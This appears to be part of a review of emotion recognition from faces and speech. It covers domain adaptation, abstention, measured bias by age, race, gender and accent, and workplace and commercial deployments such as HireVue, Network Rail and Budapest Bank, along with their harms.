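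SHOT, a method with bolder changes, assigns its own labels to the new images and retrains the network's feature layers on them. It produced both the largest gain and the largest losses on faces:

- From FERPlus to AffectNet, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 53.2%, a gain of 11.3 points.
- From FERPlus to RAF-DB, it fell from 81.0% to 67.1%, a loss of 13.9 points, and from RAF-DB to FERPlus it fell by 14.3.
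- On RAF-DB with no change of dataset at all, it fell from 92.9% to 69.7%.

Turnbull and colleagues attribute the gains to AffectNet's noisy labels. The gains may also arise because SHOT pushes the network to spread its answers evenly over the emotions, which suits a test set with equal numbers of each, such as AffectNet's. This does harm where one emotion is much more common than the rest, as happiness is in RAF-DB.

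T3A had the highest average gain on faces. It rebuilds only the network's representation of a typical example of each emotion, using the new images the network is most confident about, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Across the six transfers between single face datasets, it gained 1.8 points on average and 7.5 at best, and never lost more than 1.2. Three other methods never lost more than 0.3 points, but they gained almost nothing. T3A added about 2 milliseconds to the 125 the network already needed, while one of the more computationally demanding methods took nearly 7 seconds. T3A also did best on speech when Dong and colleagues moved from IEMOCAP to RAVDESS, raising accuracy from 37.8% to 43.8%, while the worst method lowered it to 28.7%. When they moved from scripted to improvised speech, no method gained more than 0.2 points.

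Newer methods may do better. *EMO-TTA* (2025) describes a method for models that link audio and text, and reports gains on six speech benchmarks. The method keeps running statistics of the incoming clips and does not change the model's parameters.

Without labels, a developer cannot tell whether adaptation has helped or hurt. Turnbull and colleagues suggest choosing the method by estimating the distance to the new data and how noisy its labels are. The distance is easy to estimate from unlabelled images, but a developer cannot measure label noise before the data is labelled.

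### What a few hours of labels can do

Labelled recordings from the new setting work better than any of these, and it doesn't take many. Halmai and Gosztolya continued training their English network on small amounts of Mandarin. For arousal, 10 hours were enough to match the network trained on 100 hours of Mandarin (a CCC of .548 against .554). Matching it on valence took 20 hours (.274 against .271). With only one or two hours of Mandarin, the English-trained network did better on all three ratings than one trained on the same Mandarin data alone.

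Valence probably needs more local data because speech networks get much of their valence score from words, and English words do not help in Mandarin. Halmai and Gosztolya suggest instead that valence scores were generally low because WavLM, their starting network, had learned mostly from English speech. They tested only one pair of languages and one network, and transfer between the two corpora was probably easier than usual because their protocols match.

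### Declining to answer

If the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong, it can pass those cases to a person. The simplest rule is to answer only when the highest probability it assigns to any emotion exceeds a threshold. A system that answers for 60 of 100 faces and gets 54 right is 90% accurate on those 60, but it gives no answer for the other 40.

A low probability can mean that people would disagree about the face too, or that the picture is unlike anything in the training data. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, tried to separate the two. They trained five copies of a network on FERPlus, starting each from a different random seed, and split the uncertainty of their combined answer:

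$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} H[p_i] + \text{disagreement between the copies}$$

Here *p̄* is the average of the five copies' probabilities. If every copy gives happiness and surprise .5 each, all the uncertainty is in the first term, and the face is probably ambiguous. If some copies give happiness a probability of 1 and the others give surprise a probability of 1, all the uncertainty is in the second term, and the input is probably unlike the training data.

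The first term tracked how much FERPlus's ten annotators disagreed, with a rank correlation of .66. The second term was weaker at detecting unfamiliar pictures. Adding heavy noise, blur and similar faults to the images cut a single network's accuracy from 85% to 61%. The second term ranked a damaged picture as more unfamiliar than a clean one 70% of the time, compared with 66% for a single network's confidence and 50% for chance.

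When the researchers set both methods to reject 70% of the damaged pictures, their method kept 18% of the ambiguous but undamaged faces and plain confidence kept 10%. Both methods therefore rejected most of the faces they should have kept. If the aim is only to avoid mistakes, the highest probability from one network worked better and took a fifth of the computation.

Neither kind of rule solves the problem of a new dataset. Accuracy fell from 86% on FERPlus to about 71% on RAF-DB, but the second term distinguished the two datasets only 54% of the time. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable, because RAF-DB is a mild change and the system should not overreact. For a user, it means that the error rate roughly doubled with little warning from the detector.

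## Are some groups of people misread more often than others?

Facial expression software makes more mistakes on older faces than on younger ones. There is weaker evidence that it wrongly attributes negative emotions to people who are not white. In speech, researchers have found gaps in accuracy between men and women, but which sex is misread more often depends on the corpus and method. The main audits do not cover disability.

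### How to measure unequal error

Overall accuracy counts every recording equally, so errors on a small group hardly affect it. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition* (Xu, White and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the 2,876 test photographs of RAF-DB by group. The faces are 77.4% white, 15.5% Asian and 7.1% African-American, and only 92 belong to people aged 70 or over. A system could misread all 92 and lose just 3.2 percentage points of accuracy. Only three of the 92 are labelled "anger", far too few to measure how well a system recognises anger in old people.

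Most face datasets can't be used to score a system by age because they don't record it. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) reports that only 26% of 92 face datasets include any age information, and Wang (2026) notes in *Faces or Models?* that AffectNet has no age labels. A system can therefore lead a benchmark for years while its failures on older people go unmeasured.

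Where records exist, researchers calculate two rates for each group *g*. For anger they are

$$\text{recall}_g = \frac{\text{angry people in } g \text{ whom the system calls angry}}{\text{all angry people in } g}$$

$$\text{false-alarm rate}_g = \frac{\text{other people in } g \text{ whom the system calls angry}}{\text{all other people in } g}$$

Recall and the false-alarm rate are both needed, because a system that calls every older person angry has perfect recall for anger in that group but a false-alarm rate of 100%. "Equal opportunity" means that recall is the same in every group, and "equalised odds" means that both recall and the false-alarm rate are the same. A third standard, statistical parity, requires only that the system give each answer equally often in every group. It is easy to check because it needs no emotion labels, but it is the wrong target if the groups really differ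 in how often they express an emotion. For example, if most of the men who ring a company want to complain and most of the women want to place an order, a correct system will call a larger share of the men angry.

Xu and colleagues reduced recall to a single ratio. They averaged it over all emotions for each group, then divided the lowest group's average by the highest:

$$F = \frac{\min_g \bar r_g}{\max_g \bar r_g}$$

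The standard network averaged 60.8% accuracy for people aged 70 and over and 80.2% for children up to three. *F*, the lowest group's accuracy divided by the highest group's, was .76 for age, .89 for race and .98 for gender.

An average can also hide differences between speakers. Software that is 70% accurate for each of ten speakers has the same average as software that is 95% accurate for five of them and 45% accurate for the other five. Some researchers therefore score each speaker separately to compare them, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did in their replication. Switching to another network may not help the people the first one misreads. *EMOVOME* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which mostly the same speakers were "good" or "bad" across different pre-trained speech models.

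### Older faces

Wang tested five publicly released networks on FACES, a set of 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults. Of the adults, 58 were young (19 to 31), 56 middle-aged (39 to 55) and 57 older (69 to 80). Each person posed anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face twice each, with the same lighting and background. The networks cover three designs and two training sets, so the effect of the design can be separated from that of the data. Accuracy is in per cent.

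| Network | Trained on | Young | Middle-aged | Older | Loss, young to older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCS | AffectNet | 92.0 | 84.8 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| POSTER++ | AffectNet | 89.2 | 82.4 | 77.5 | 11.7 |
| QCS | RAF-DB | 77.7 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 15.2 |
| POSTER++ | RAF-DB | 74.3 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 13.6 |
| NLA | RAF-DB | 61.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 | 14.7 |

The two training sets led to different mistakes. The networks trained on AffectNet recognised more than 90% of young neutral faces but only about 31% of older ones, and they called 62% of the older neutral faces sad or angry. People's faces are at rest most of the time, so this mistake would be common in a care home. The networks trained on RAF-DB did much better on neutral faces but lost most of their accuracy on disgust, fear and anger. All five networks recognised happiness almost perfectly at every age.

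People also find older faces harder to read. When 154 raters chose among the six expressions, they picked the intended one for 85% of photographs of young adults and 76% of those of older adults. Older raters did no better on older faces than young raters did. *Synthetic vs Human Emotional Faces* (2024) found that the effect depends on the emotion, with people reading anger and surprise better on young faces but disgust better on old ones.

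Wang also built a simple classifier that used only how far points on each face had moved from their position in the same person's neutral photograph. It scored 8.3 points lower on older faces, and since it had no information about skin, wrinkles cannot be the only reason older expressions are harder to recognise. Older adults also seemed to differ more from one another in how they posed anger, fear and happiness, though these differences were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

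The next table shows how many points people and networks lost on each expression. Here the networks, like the raters, had only six options.

| Expression | Trained on AffectNet | Trained on RAF-DB | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60.7 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| Fear | 0.0 | 37.3 | 1.9 |
| Disgust | 1.3 | 30.5 | 13.1 |
| Anger | gained 2.2 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| Sadness | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
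| All | 11.7 | 16.3 | 8.6 |

Wang concludes that most of the gap comes from the models. This is clearly right for some expressions. The networks trained on AffectNet misread 56% of the older neutral faces that at least nine in ten raters got right. The overall evidence is less one-sided, because these networks' accuracy fell only about three points more than people's did, although the accuracy of those trained on RAF-DB fell about twice as much as people's.

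Several other possible causes did not explain the age gap. Networks with 12 million and 83 million parameters had nearly the same gap, and adjusting for lighting or for the strength of the expression did not remove it. Cropping the faces more loosely cut the RAF-DB networks' accuracy on young faces by 26 to 44 points, but the gap stayed between 12 and 14 points.

Wang then froze each network and trained a new final layer on FACES photographs of 36 people. When trained on young people's photographs, the new layer was 11 to 21 points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. Training it on older people's photographs instead cut the gap to 4 points or less and raised accuracy on older faces by 6 to 14 points. The frozen parts of the networks therefore already contained most of the information needed to read older faces.

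This result is encouraging, but some of the gap closed because accuracy on young faces fell. For the three RAF-DB networks, the layer trained on older people was at least 3 points less accurate on young faces than the layer trained on young people. A layer trained on both age groups is probably the better choice, since it kept 76% to 94% of the gain on older faces. The result is also less impressive because the layer trained only on young people was already far more accurate on older faces than the original networks. For QCS trained on RAF-DB, accuracy on older faces was 78.2% with this layer and 62.6% without it. The new layer had one fewer wrong answer to choose from, because FACES has no surprised faces, but many of the original networks' errors on older faces probably came from the move from web photographs to studio portraits.

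Confidence scores were also less reliable for older people. In the RAF-DB networks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was .10 to .20 for young faces and .18 to .33 for older ones. A rule that sends uncertain cases to a human would therefore work worse for older people.

Commercial systems have the same weakness. Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021), in *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, ran the FACES photographs through Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound in 2019 and 2020. All four were most accurate on young adults and least accurate on older ones, and none exceeded 68% accuracy on older adults. Differences between men and women did not explain the gap. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) notes that accuracy on older adults was especially low for angry and neutral faces. Wang's networks trained on AffectNet also did badly on older adults' neutral faces, but not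 on their angry ones.

All nine systems therefore did worse on older adults, but they were all tested on photographs of the same 171 people posing in a studio. Evidence from other photographs is thinner. Xu and colleagues tested their network on web photographs, where it averaged 60.8% for people aged 70 and over and 74.9% for people aged 20 to 39, but the older group had only 92 faces. *EmotioNet Challenge* (2017) reported no age bias in a contest on web photographs, where one entry's accuracy was .943 for people aged 20 to 39 and .941 for the oldest group. But that group included everyone over 40, an algorithm had estimated the ages, and most of the people in the photographs were young. The contest probably included too few people in their seventies to detect lower accuracy at that age.

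### Race

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared how Face++ and Microsoft's Face API scored photographs of Black and white professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players. Microsoft's service rated them as more contemptuous only when their expression was ambiguous, and the difference disappeared as their smiles widened. Rhue wrote in The Conversation (*Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*) that Black players scored on average twice as high as white players on anger with Face++ and three times as high on contempt with Microsoft's service. These results apply to the two services as they were in 2018.

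Khan and Stinson (2025) tested newer networks and more groups in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*. They ran two networks, one trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces in which annotators had judged each person's race. They then sampled 2,650 of the predictions, spread evenly over races and emotions, and checked whether the people were smiling or neutral. Among people whom the networks had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, 84% of Black people were smiling or neutral (33% smiling, 51% neutral), compared with 56% of white people (23% smiling, 33% neutral). The share of neutral faces was significantly higher for all six other groups than for white people, and the share of smiling faces was higher for four of the six.

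These figures don't prove that the networks make false alarms more often for Black people, because they also depend on how many people in each group looked angry. Suppose a network flags 5% of smiling faces and 80% of angry ones as angry, whatever the person's race. In a group with 1,000 smiling and 100 angry faces, 50 of the 130 alarms are false, or 38%. In a group with 1,000 smiling and 50 angry faces, 50 of the 90 alarms are false, or 56%. Khan and Stinson did not report false-alarm rates. But their result agrees with Rhue's, which controlled for smiling, so some racial bias is the most likely explanation.

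Recall by race shows a different pattern. Xu and colleagues' network averaged 76.3% for Black faces, 74.7% for white faces and 67.8% for Asian faces, although RAF-DB has twice as many Asian faces as Black ones, so the number of photographs doesn't determine accuracy by itself. But the test set has only 204 Black faces, and the scores are unstable. Adding altered copies of the training images raised the score for Black women from 61.6% to 87.6% and lowered the score for Black men from 77.0% to 66.4%.

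### Voices: gender, language and accent

Studies have found that speech networks recognise emotion better in one sex than the other, but which sex varies. *EMOVOME* describes a study in which the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for arousal on MSP-Podcast was .234 lower for women than for men. Spanish studies have found differences in both directions, and one of them used only one man and one woman.

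Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) tested in *Is It Still Fair?* whether a network that recognises emotion equally well in men and women in one language still does so in another. They trained networks on 49,018 English clips from MSP-Podcast, almost equally divided between men and women, and adapted them to BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin dataset. Each network answered yes or no for one emotion, so guessing would score an unweighted average recall (UAR) of 50%. With one transfer method, UAR for anger was 65% for men and 68% for women in English, but 58% and 72% in Mandarin. With another method, the Mandarin scores were 64% for men and 48% for women, so the transfer method can affect which gender's emotions are recognised less accurately.

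Upadhyay and colleagues then tried reweighting, which gives some training clips more influence so that gender and emotion are no longer linked in the training data. In English, this cut the gap in how often the network called men and women angry from .380 to .159. In Mandarin, the gap fell from .534 to .321, although they say there was no improvement, and it was still twice as large as in English.

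Their own remedy uses adversarial training. According to *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022), other researchers had used this method against gender bias in speech emotion networks by 2019. It works like the adversarial alignment of datasets, except that the extra classifier tries to guess the speaker's gender, in both languages at once. For anger in Mandarin, this gave 68% for men and 70% for women. It lowered overall UAR by 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the emotion, and required gender labels for the Mandarin training clips.

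However, small gender gaps in this study are not very reliable. Upadhyay and colleagues report two sets of results for the same reweighted network on Mandarin anger. The network does better on women in one set (58% against 50%) and on men in the other (53% against 45%).

Derington, Wierstorf and colleagues (2025) put eleven networks trained on MSP-Podcast through 2,029 pass-or-fail tests in *Testing Correctness, Fairness, and Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition Models*. Correctness tests check, for instance, that the CCC is above .5. Robustness tests check that the output stays nearly the same when the recording has background noise or comes from a poor phone line. Fairness tests compare groups by sex, pitch of voice, language and accent. For accent, people with 31 different accents read the same English paragraph, and the network should give each accent about the same average rating.

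Groups always differ a little by chance, so the researchers simulated networks answering at random 1,000 times and used the largest difference between groups as the limit. A real network fails if its difference is larger. For accents, with 60 clips per group, the limit was a difference of .075 between averages on a scale from 0 to 1, so moderate accent bias could go unnoticed. For six languages, with 2,000 clips each, the limit was .03.

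No network passed every fairness test, but each passed at least 88% of them for every type of output. Derington and colleagues conclude that most of the networks have slight biases between languages. A high pass rate does not make a network good, though. The one that passed the most tests, 98%, had a CCC of only .14 for valence. A network that barely responds to emotion is useless, but it treats people equally because it gives everyone similar ratings.

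Like Wagner and colleagues' best model, several of the networks that were best at valence relied on the words spoken, but this reliance was clear only in English. An English speaker who says something cheerful in a flat voice will therefore get a higher valence rating than someone who says the same thing just as flatly in another language.

Poor robustness can also make a model unfair. Adding a single cough to each podcast clip made HuBERT change 37% of its "neutral" labels to "happy", probably because coughs resemble laughter. Software like this would regularly misjudge a caller with a chronic cough.

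Networks that use words may also misjudge emotion in some dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined how text emotion models respond to African American Vernacular English in tweets. For the tweets with the most dialect, the researchers used only labels from African American annotators fluent in the dialect, since outsiders might misread the tone. The study covered written text, and speech networks may behave differently.

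### Causes and remedies

Unequal error rates between groups can come from who is in the data, how raters judged their emotions, what the network learned, or real differences in how people express emotion. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

If the data contain too few people from a group, developers can collect more recordings of them or combine several datasets. *Building a Gender-Bias-Resistant Super Corpus as a Deep Learning Baseline* (2025) reports that speech networks trained on combined English corpora had lower gender bias than those trained on one, while removing noise and normalising the recordings were not enough. Giving the group's existing recordings more weight in training is cheaper, but it adds no variety. If a training set has only a handful of angry people over 70, the network mostly learns those particular faces. To know which groups are missing,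 developers also have to hold sensitive information about people, including their age and ethnicity.

More data from the same source will not correct raters' prejudices, and a normal test will not reveal them, because the same kind of people labelled the test clips. In RAF-DB's test set, men make up 44% of the faces but 73% of the angry ones. The web may contain more pictures of angry men, or the labellers may have been quicker to see anger in a man's face. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It found that in a huge collection of web images, men appeared with anger, women with happiness and older people with negative emotions more often than expected. However, automatic classifiers had guessed each person's gender and age, and their errors could account for some of this.

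Developers can check the labels for prejudice by comparing them with facial movements. If a man and a woman show the same action units and raters call only the man angry, the labels are biased. *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes programs by Chen and Joo that check popular expression datasets in this way. The check requires reliable action unit codes, which are expensive to get from experts. Annotators from the speakers' own community, like those who labelled the tweets, can produce less biased labels in the first place, but they are harder to recruit than anonymous online workers.

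When the network itself has learned a bad shortcut, such as treating an older person's creases as a frown, the easiest remedy is to retrain its final layer on a few dozen suitable people, and Wang's results suggest that this can work. Xu and colleagues tried two more ambitious remedies. First, they gave the network each person's race, age and gender along with the photograph. This requires knowing or guessing these things about everyone the camera sees, which may cause legal problems. They also tried to remove this information from the network's features. An extra branch guesses the person's group, and training changes the features to make that guess harder by lowering a "confusion loss".

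$$L = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_s$$

where *S* is the number of groups and *p* is the branch's probability for group *s*. With three races, the loss is lowest, at 1.10, when the branch gives each a probability of one third. If it gives one race .9 and the others .05 each, the loss is 2.03. This method needs group labels during training but not in use.

Xu and colleagues' method raised the fairness ratio *F* from .89 to .92 for race and from .76 to .81 for age. The improvement for race was real, since the score for Asian faces rose from 67.8% to 70.4% and no other race lost accuracy. The ratio for age rose mostly because the score for the youngest children, who had done best, fell from 80.2% to 65.0%. The score for people aged 70 and over rose by only 1.4 points. Any fairness score that compares groups can improve when the best-scoring group gets worse, so developers should also report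 the accuracy for each group. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports better accuracy and fairness on RAF-DB than Xu and colleagues.

None of this removes real differences in expression. People also find older faces harder to read, so even a network as good as a human rater would make more mistakes on them. One remedy is to compare each person with their own resting face or normal voice, as Wang's geometric classifier did with the neutral photographs. This requires a reference recording of each person, which a care home could make for its residents but a shop could not make for its customers.

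Such a comparison might matter most for disabled people, about whom there is little evidence. Wang, Khan and Stinson, and Derington and colleagues did not group people by disability. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, and a network that mistakes an older person's resting face for sadness may well make the same mistake with a face that moves little. Autistic people may use their faces and voices differently. If raters who are not autistic misjudge them, the training labels will be wrong, and collecting more data with the same raters would repeat the error.

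## Where are these systems used, and how can they do harm?

Employers use emotion recognition most in call centres, trucking and fast food, and it is now spreading to offices, according to *Can AI really measure how your employees feel?* in the human resources trade publication HCAMag. These systems are hard to count because vendors and journalists use "emotion AI" for very different products, including some that only detect polite words.

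### In use, on trial and on paper

The US insurer MetLife has for years used software that tracks the energy, pace and tone of its call-centre agents' voices. According to Tech Brew, it shows a coffee cup on the screen of an agent who sounds tired. An analysis for the California Legislature names the supplier as Cogito, now Verint, and the health insurer Humana as another user. Supervisors also get a report on which agents received the most prompts.

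Other vendors sell similar functions. In *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) examined the documentation of several leading products. Some vendors claim to rate "friendliness" and "empathy" from tone of voice, and some products tell agents how to speak during the call. The documentation shows which functions an employer could switch on, but Christl could not establish how employers in Europe use them.

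In *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) report on their November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents were under constant voice recording. Such recording typically includes sentiment analysis, but Pannini and Benassi give no separate figure for it. Developers and managers usually assure staff that the software analyses only the technical content of calls, but many of the union representatives interviewed in eight call centres suspected that tone might count too. Agents can't easily check, because a low score could come from the words, the voice or both.

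Some well-known examples of emotion AI may not involve emotion. Burger King is testing a headset assistant called Patty. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows*, a summary of an article by the journalist Ellen Cushing, describes it as rating workers' friendliness. But *Fast Food Companies Are Turning Restaurants Into AI Surveillance Panopticons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Patty checks whether drive-through staff say "please" and "thank you", which a speech recogniser and a list of words could do. Patty also reports when a soda fountain is running low, according to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026). *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026) reports that workers at the British firm called the scoring "oppressive and dystopian", but a program can score calls without judging emotions, for instance by checking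 whether the agent followed the script.

Imentiv markets emotional analysis for job interviews. An older product, from the Munich company Retorio, ranks applicants by personality from their faces, voices and words in 60-second video answers. Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reported in 2021 that Airtame, a maker of screen-sharing devices, had used Retorio's product for hiring. Airtame's former head of personnel showed the magazine a chart in which recent sales hires with higher scores for conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness did best at work. But a chart of several people can't show that the profiling works, especially when the same software helped to choose them.

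Not all office products that track emotion analyse the face or voice. MorphCast already sells software that analyses faces in video meetings. When Cushing tried it in a meeting with her boss, it rated her mostly "amused", "determined" and "interested". The furniture maker Framery has only tested its chairs, which have sensors for heart rate and breathing. Aware, an add-on for the messaging service Slack, rates the sentiment of typed messages.

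Cameras with software from Visage Technologies are in use in trucks to monitor drivers' faces for tiredness or inattention, according to InternetUA's *На роботі можуть стежити за кожною вашою реакцією* (2026), though the usual lists of emotions don't include tiredness. In 2021, Scientific American reported that major carmakers were putting emotion recognition into their next generations of vehicles. The same article listed border checkpoints, where systems look for threats, and classrooms, where they look for boredom or disruption. It described these systems as "being used or tested" without separating the two, so it is weak evidence that any of them is routine now.

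Advertisers and market researchers usually use these systems to measure crowds. At a conference in Liverpool in February 2020, 24 cameras from the Texas company Zenus followed visitors around the stands, and software rated their faces for "happiness" and "engagement". At another trade show, Zenus told Hilton that its puppies-and-ice-cream event had been more engaging than its open bar. When the article appeared, the Canadian company VSBLTY and the brewer Grupo Modelo were planning to put cameras in 50,000 shops in Latin America by 2027.

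Voice assistants and companion apps may also use emotion recognition, but this is hard to tell from outside. A developer can instruct the speech language model behind such an app to respond to a user's mood without buying a separate emotion product or labelling anything in the app as emotion recognition.

Patent applications show only that companies are interested in these systems. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta have applied for patents on ways to collect information about workers' emotions, according to The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026). Toohey (2026), in *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings*, describes a device that would infer its wearer's emotions from sighs and laughter. Researchers who read 86 patent applications for emotion recognition at work found that the applicants often claimed to reveal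 internal states as well as expressions, and proposed actions that could affect people's jobs.

### Four cases and what came of them

The US company HireVue sells software that sorts job applicants by their recorded answers to set questions, and it used to score their facial expressions too. In 2019 a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. EPIC (2021) argued that HireVue's claims to measure qualities such as "emotional intelligence" were unproven and that its tools were invasive and prone to bias.

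HireVue stopped analysing faces in March 2020 and announced this the following January. According to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, the company said that language-analysis software had improved so much that visual analysis no longer added significant value. Its chief data scientist told Kahn (2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*) that non-verbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

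These are the company's own figures, and it had a reason to play down a feature it had just removed. They are plausible, though, since speech networks also get much of their performance from words. If they are right, employers had been screening applicants partly on a signal that carried almost no information. HireVue removed only the facial analysis. Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that the company still used intonation, and an outside audit recommended that it check for bias against accents.

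Microsoft once advertised that its software could detect what a person was feeling, but in June 2022 it announced that its Face API, a cloud service for analysing faces, would stop inferring emotional states. The announcement, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, cites privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the difficulty of generalising the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and groups of people. New customers lost the feature on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. Microsoft kept the technology for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people, and its Azure cloud service still offers sentiment analysis of staff messages, according to The Decoder.

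The facts of the third case are disputed. From 2022, Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, tested AI cameras at stations including London Euston, Leeds and Reading, mostly to detect problems such as trespassing, overcrowding and slippery floors. Some cameras photographed passengers at the ticket barriers and sent the images to Amazon's Rekognition software. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained documents about this through a freedom of information request. According to Lancefield (2024), in *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*, the documents show that the system could assess whether a person was happy, sad or angry, and Network Rail wrote that this could "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

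A Network Rail spokesperson said that no emotions had been analysed. But the head of Purple Transform, a company that worked on the trials, told Wired that the emotion function had been discontinued during the tests and that no images had been stored while it was active (Security Today, *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech*). This implies that the function ran for a while. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) also states that emotions were analysed at some of the eight stations. Network Rail has ended the part of the scheme that estimated passengers' age and gender, and Big Brother Watch has complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces British privacy law.

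In Hungary, Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and every night a program searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. The program ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose from the list whom to ring back. Callers knew nothing about the analysis and had no way to object. The Hungarian regulator summarised the case in *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the European Data Protection Board. The bank also used the results to rate its staff, according to CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine*.

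In February 2022 the regulator fined the bank about €650,000 and ordered it to stop processing its customers' emotions. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) reports that a court later upheld the decision. The regulator did not hold that analysing calls with AI is unlawful in itself, so a bank that informed its customers and let them refuse might have had a different result.

### Wrong guesses that count against people

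The bank's list also shows a statistical problem that would remain even with good software. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 calls, of which 200 are from truly angry people. Its software has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 80% and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves 90% of the other calls alone. It then flags 160 of the angry callers, and also 980 of the 9,800 who are not angry. The share of flags that are right is

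$$\frac{160}{160 + 980} \approx 14\%$$

This is the same calculation as for the scowls earlier, except that anger is much rarer here. The system is 89.8% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

The assumed sensitivity and specificity are also generous. Their average, called unweighted average recall, is 85%, but the best network in Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' replication reached about 72% on children's speech to a robot dog. That result is only a rough guide to performance on bank customers, but if the software correctly classified 72% of angry calls and 72% of the others, it would flag 144 angry callers and 2,744 others, so about 5% of the flagged callers would be angry.

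The bank could make the software stricter. If it flagged only 40% of angry calls and 1% of the rest, 80 flags would be correct and 98 wrong, so 45% would be right. But the software would miss 120 of the 200 angry callers. Which setting is better depends on what happens after a flag. If a member of staff rings the customer to ask whether everything is all right, 980 wrong flags would take up some staff time and puzzle some customers, and the lower threshold may be worth using.

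The same mistakes do much more damage if they count against the agents. Suppose each agent takes 200 calls, and the software still catches 80% of angry callers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. An average agent has 4 angry callers and gets about 23 flags, of which about 20 are false. An agent with twice as many angry callers gets about 26. Now suppose another agent has an average number of angry callers but a false alarm rate of 15%, perhaps because many of the customers have an accent that was rare in the training data. That agent gets about 33 flags, more than the agent with twice as many angry callers. A modest difference in error rates between groups can therefore affect the number of flags more than a large difference in how many callers are angry.

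Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Some workers reported drops in their scores that nobody could explain, and many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of the software. Many representatives suspected that the software was sensitive to accents and could disadvantage neurodivergent staff. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the scoring rules, but it is consistent with the differences between groups that researchers have measured.

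Ordinary circumstances can also cause errors. A customer who speaks loudly may be distressed, or may be in a crowded place or on a bad line, as CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* points out. In hiring, the person affected may never learn that the software made a mistake. The American Civil Liberties Union has alleged that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, whose rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims, according to The Decoder.

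### Right guesses that nobody agreed to

Better software would reduce the harm from wrong guesses, but correct guesses can also cause harm. Someone who rings a bank about a late payment may be trying not to sound frightened. If the software detects the fear and the agent's screen suggests a more expensive loan, the pressure works because the software guessed correctly. CX Today lists uses of this type that call centres should scrutinise closely, such as sending callers tagged as "frustrated" to staff who try to stop customers leaving, giving callers a vulnerability score, and using emotion to decide what else to sell them.

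Emotion recognition could be used to sell loans to frightened people, but this is a risk rather than a documented pattern. Experienced salespeople notice fear without it, but software can analyse every call, store the result and pass it to somebody who was never in the conversation. The Budapest program kept its results with the recordings for 45 days. Train passengers had less choice than callers, who can hang up, because they had to go through the ticket barriers to catch a train.

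Fifteen US workers who discussed emotion AI with researchers saw it as a deep violation of their privacy. According to HR Dive, some research finds that adults exposed to the technology also worry about psychological harm and losing autonomy. People normally choose whom to tell that they are grieving or unhappy at work, and accurate software would take that choice away.

### Performing for the software

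A scoring system can also affect people it scores correctly. MetLife's coffee cup icon prompts agents to sound more energetic, whatever the reason for their tiredness. Sociologists call the effort of showing the feelings a job requires "emotional labour", and service workers have always done it. Software makes it continuous because it can monitor every call, whereas a supervisor can listen only to a sample.

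From interviews with the 15 workers, the researchers concluded that emotion AI may enforce employers' expectations about feelings, and that workers may put on emotions partly to keep their real ones private. Cushing imagines having to do "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful" on top of her job. According to Scientific American, AI interviews had become so common in South Korea by 2021 that job coaches often made their clients practise for them.

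Practice of this kind also distorts the measurement. Once agents know that a bright voice earns a better score, the score partly measures how well they have learned to produce one, and the employer may mistake this performance for contentment.

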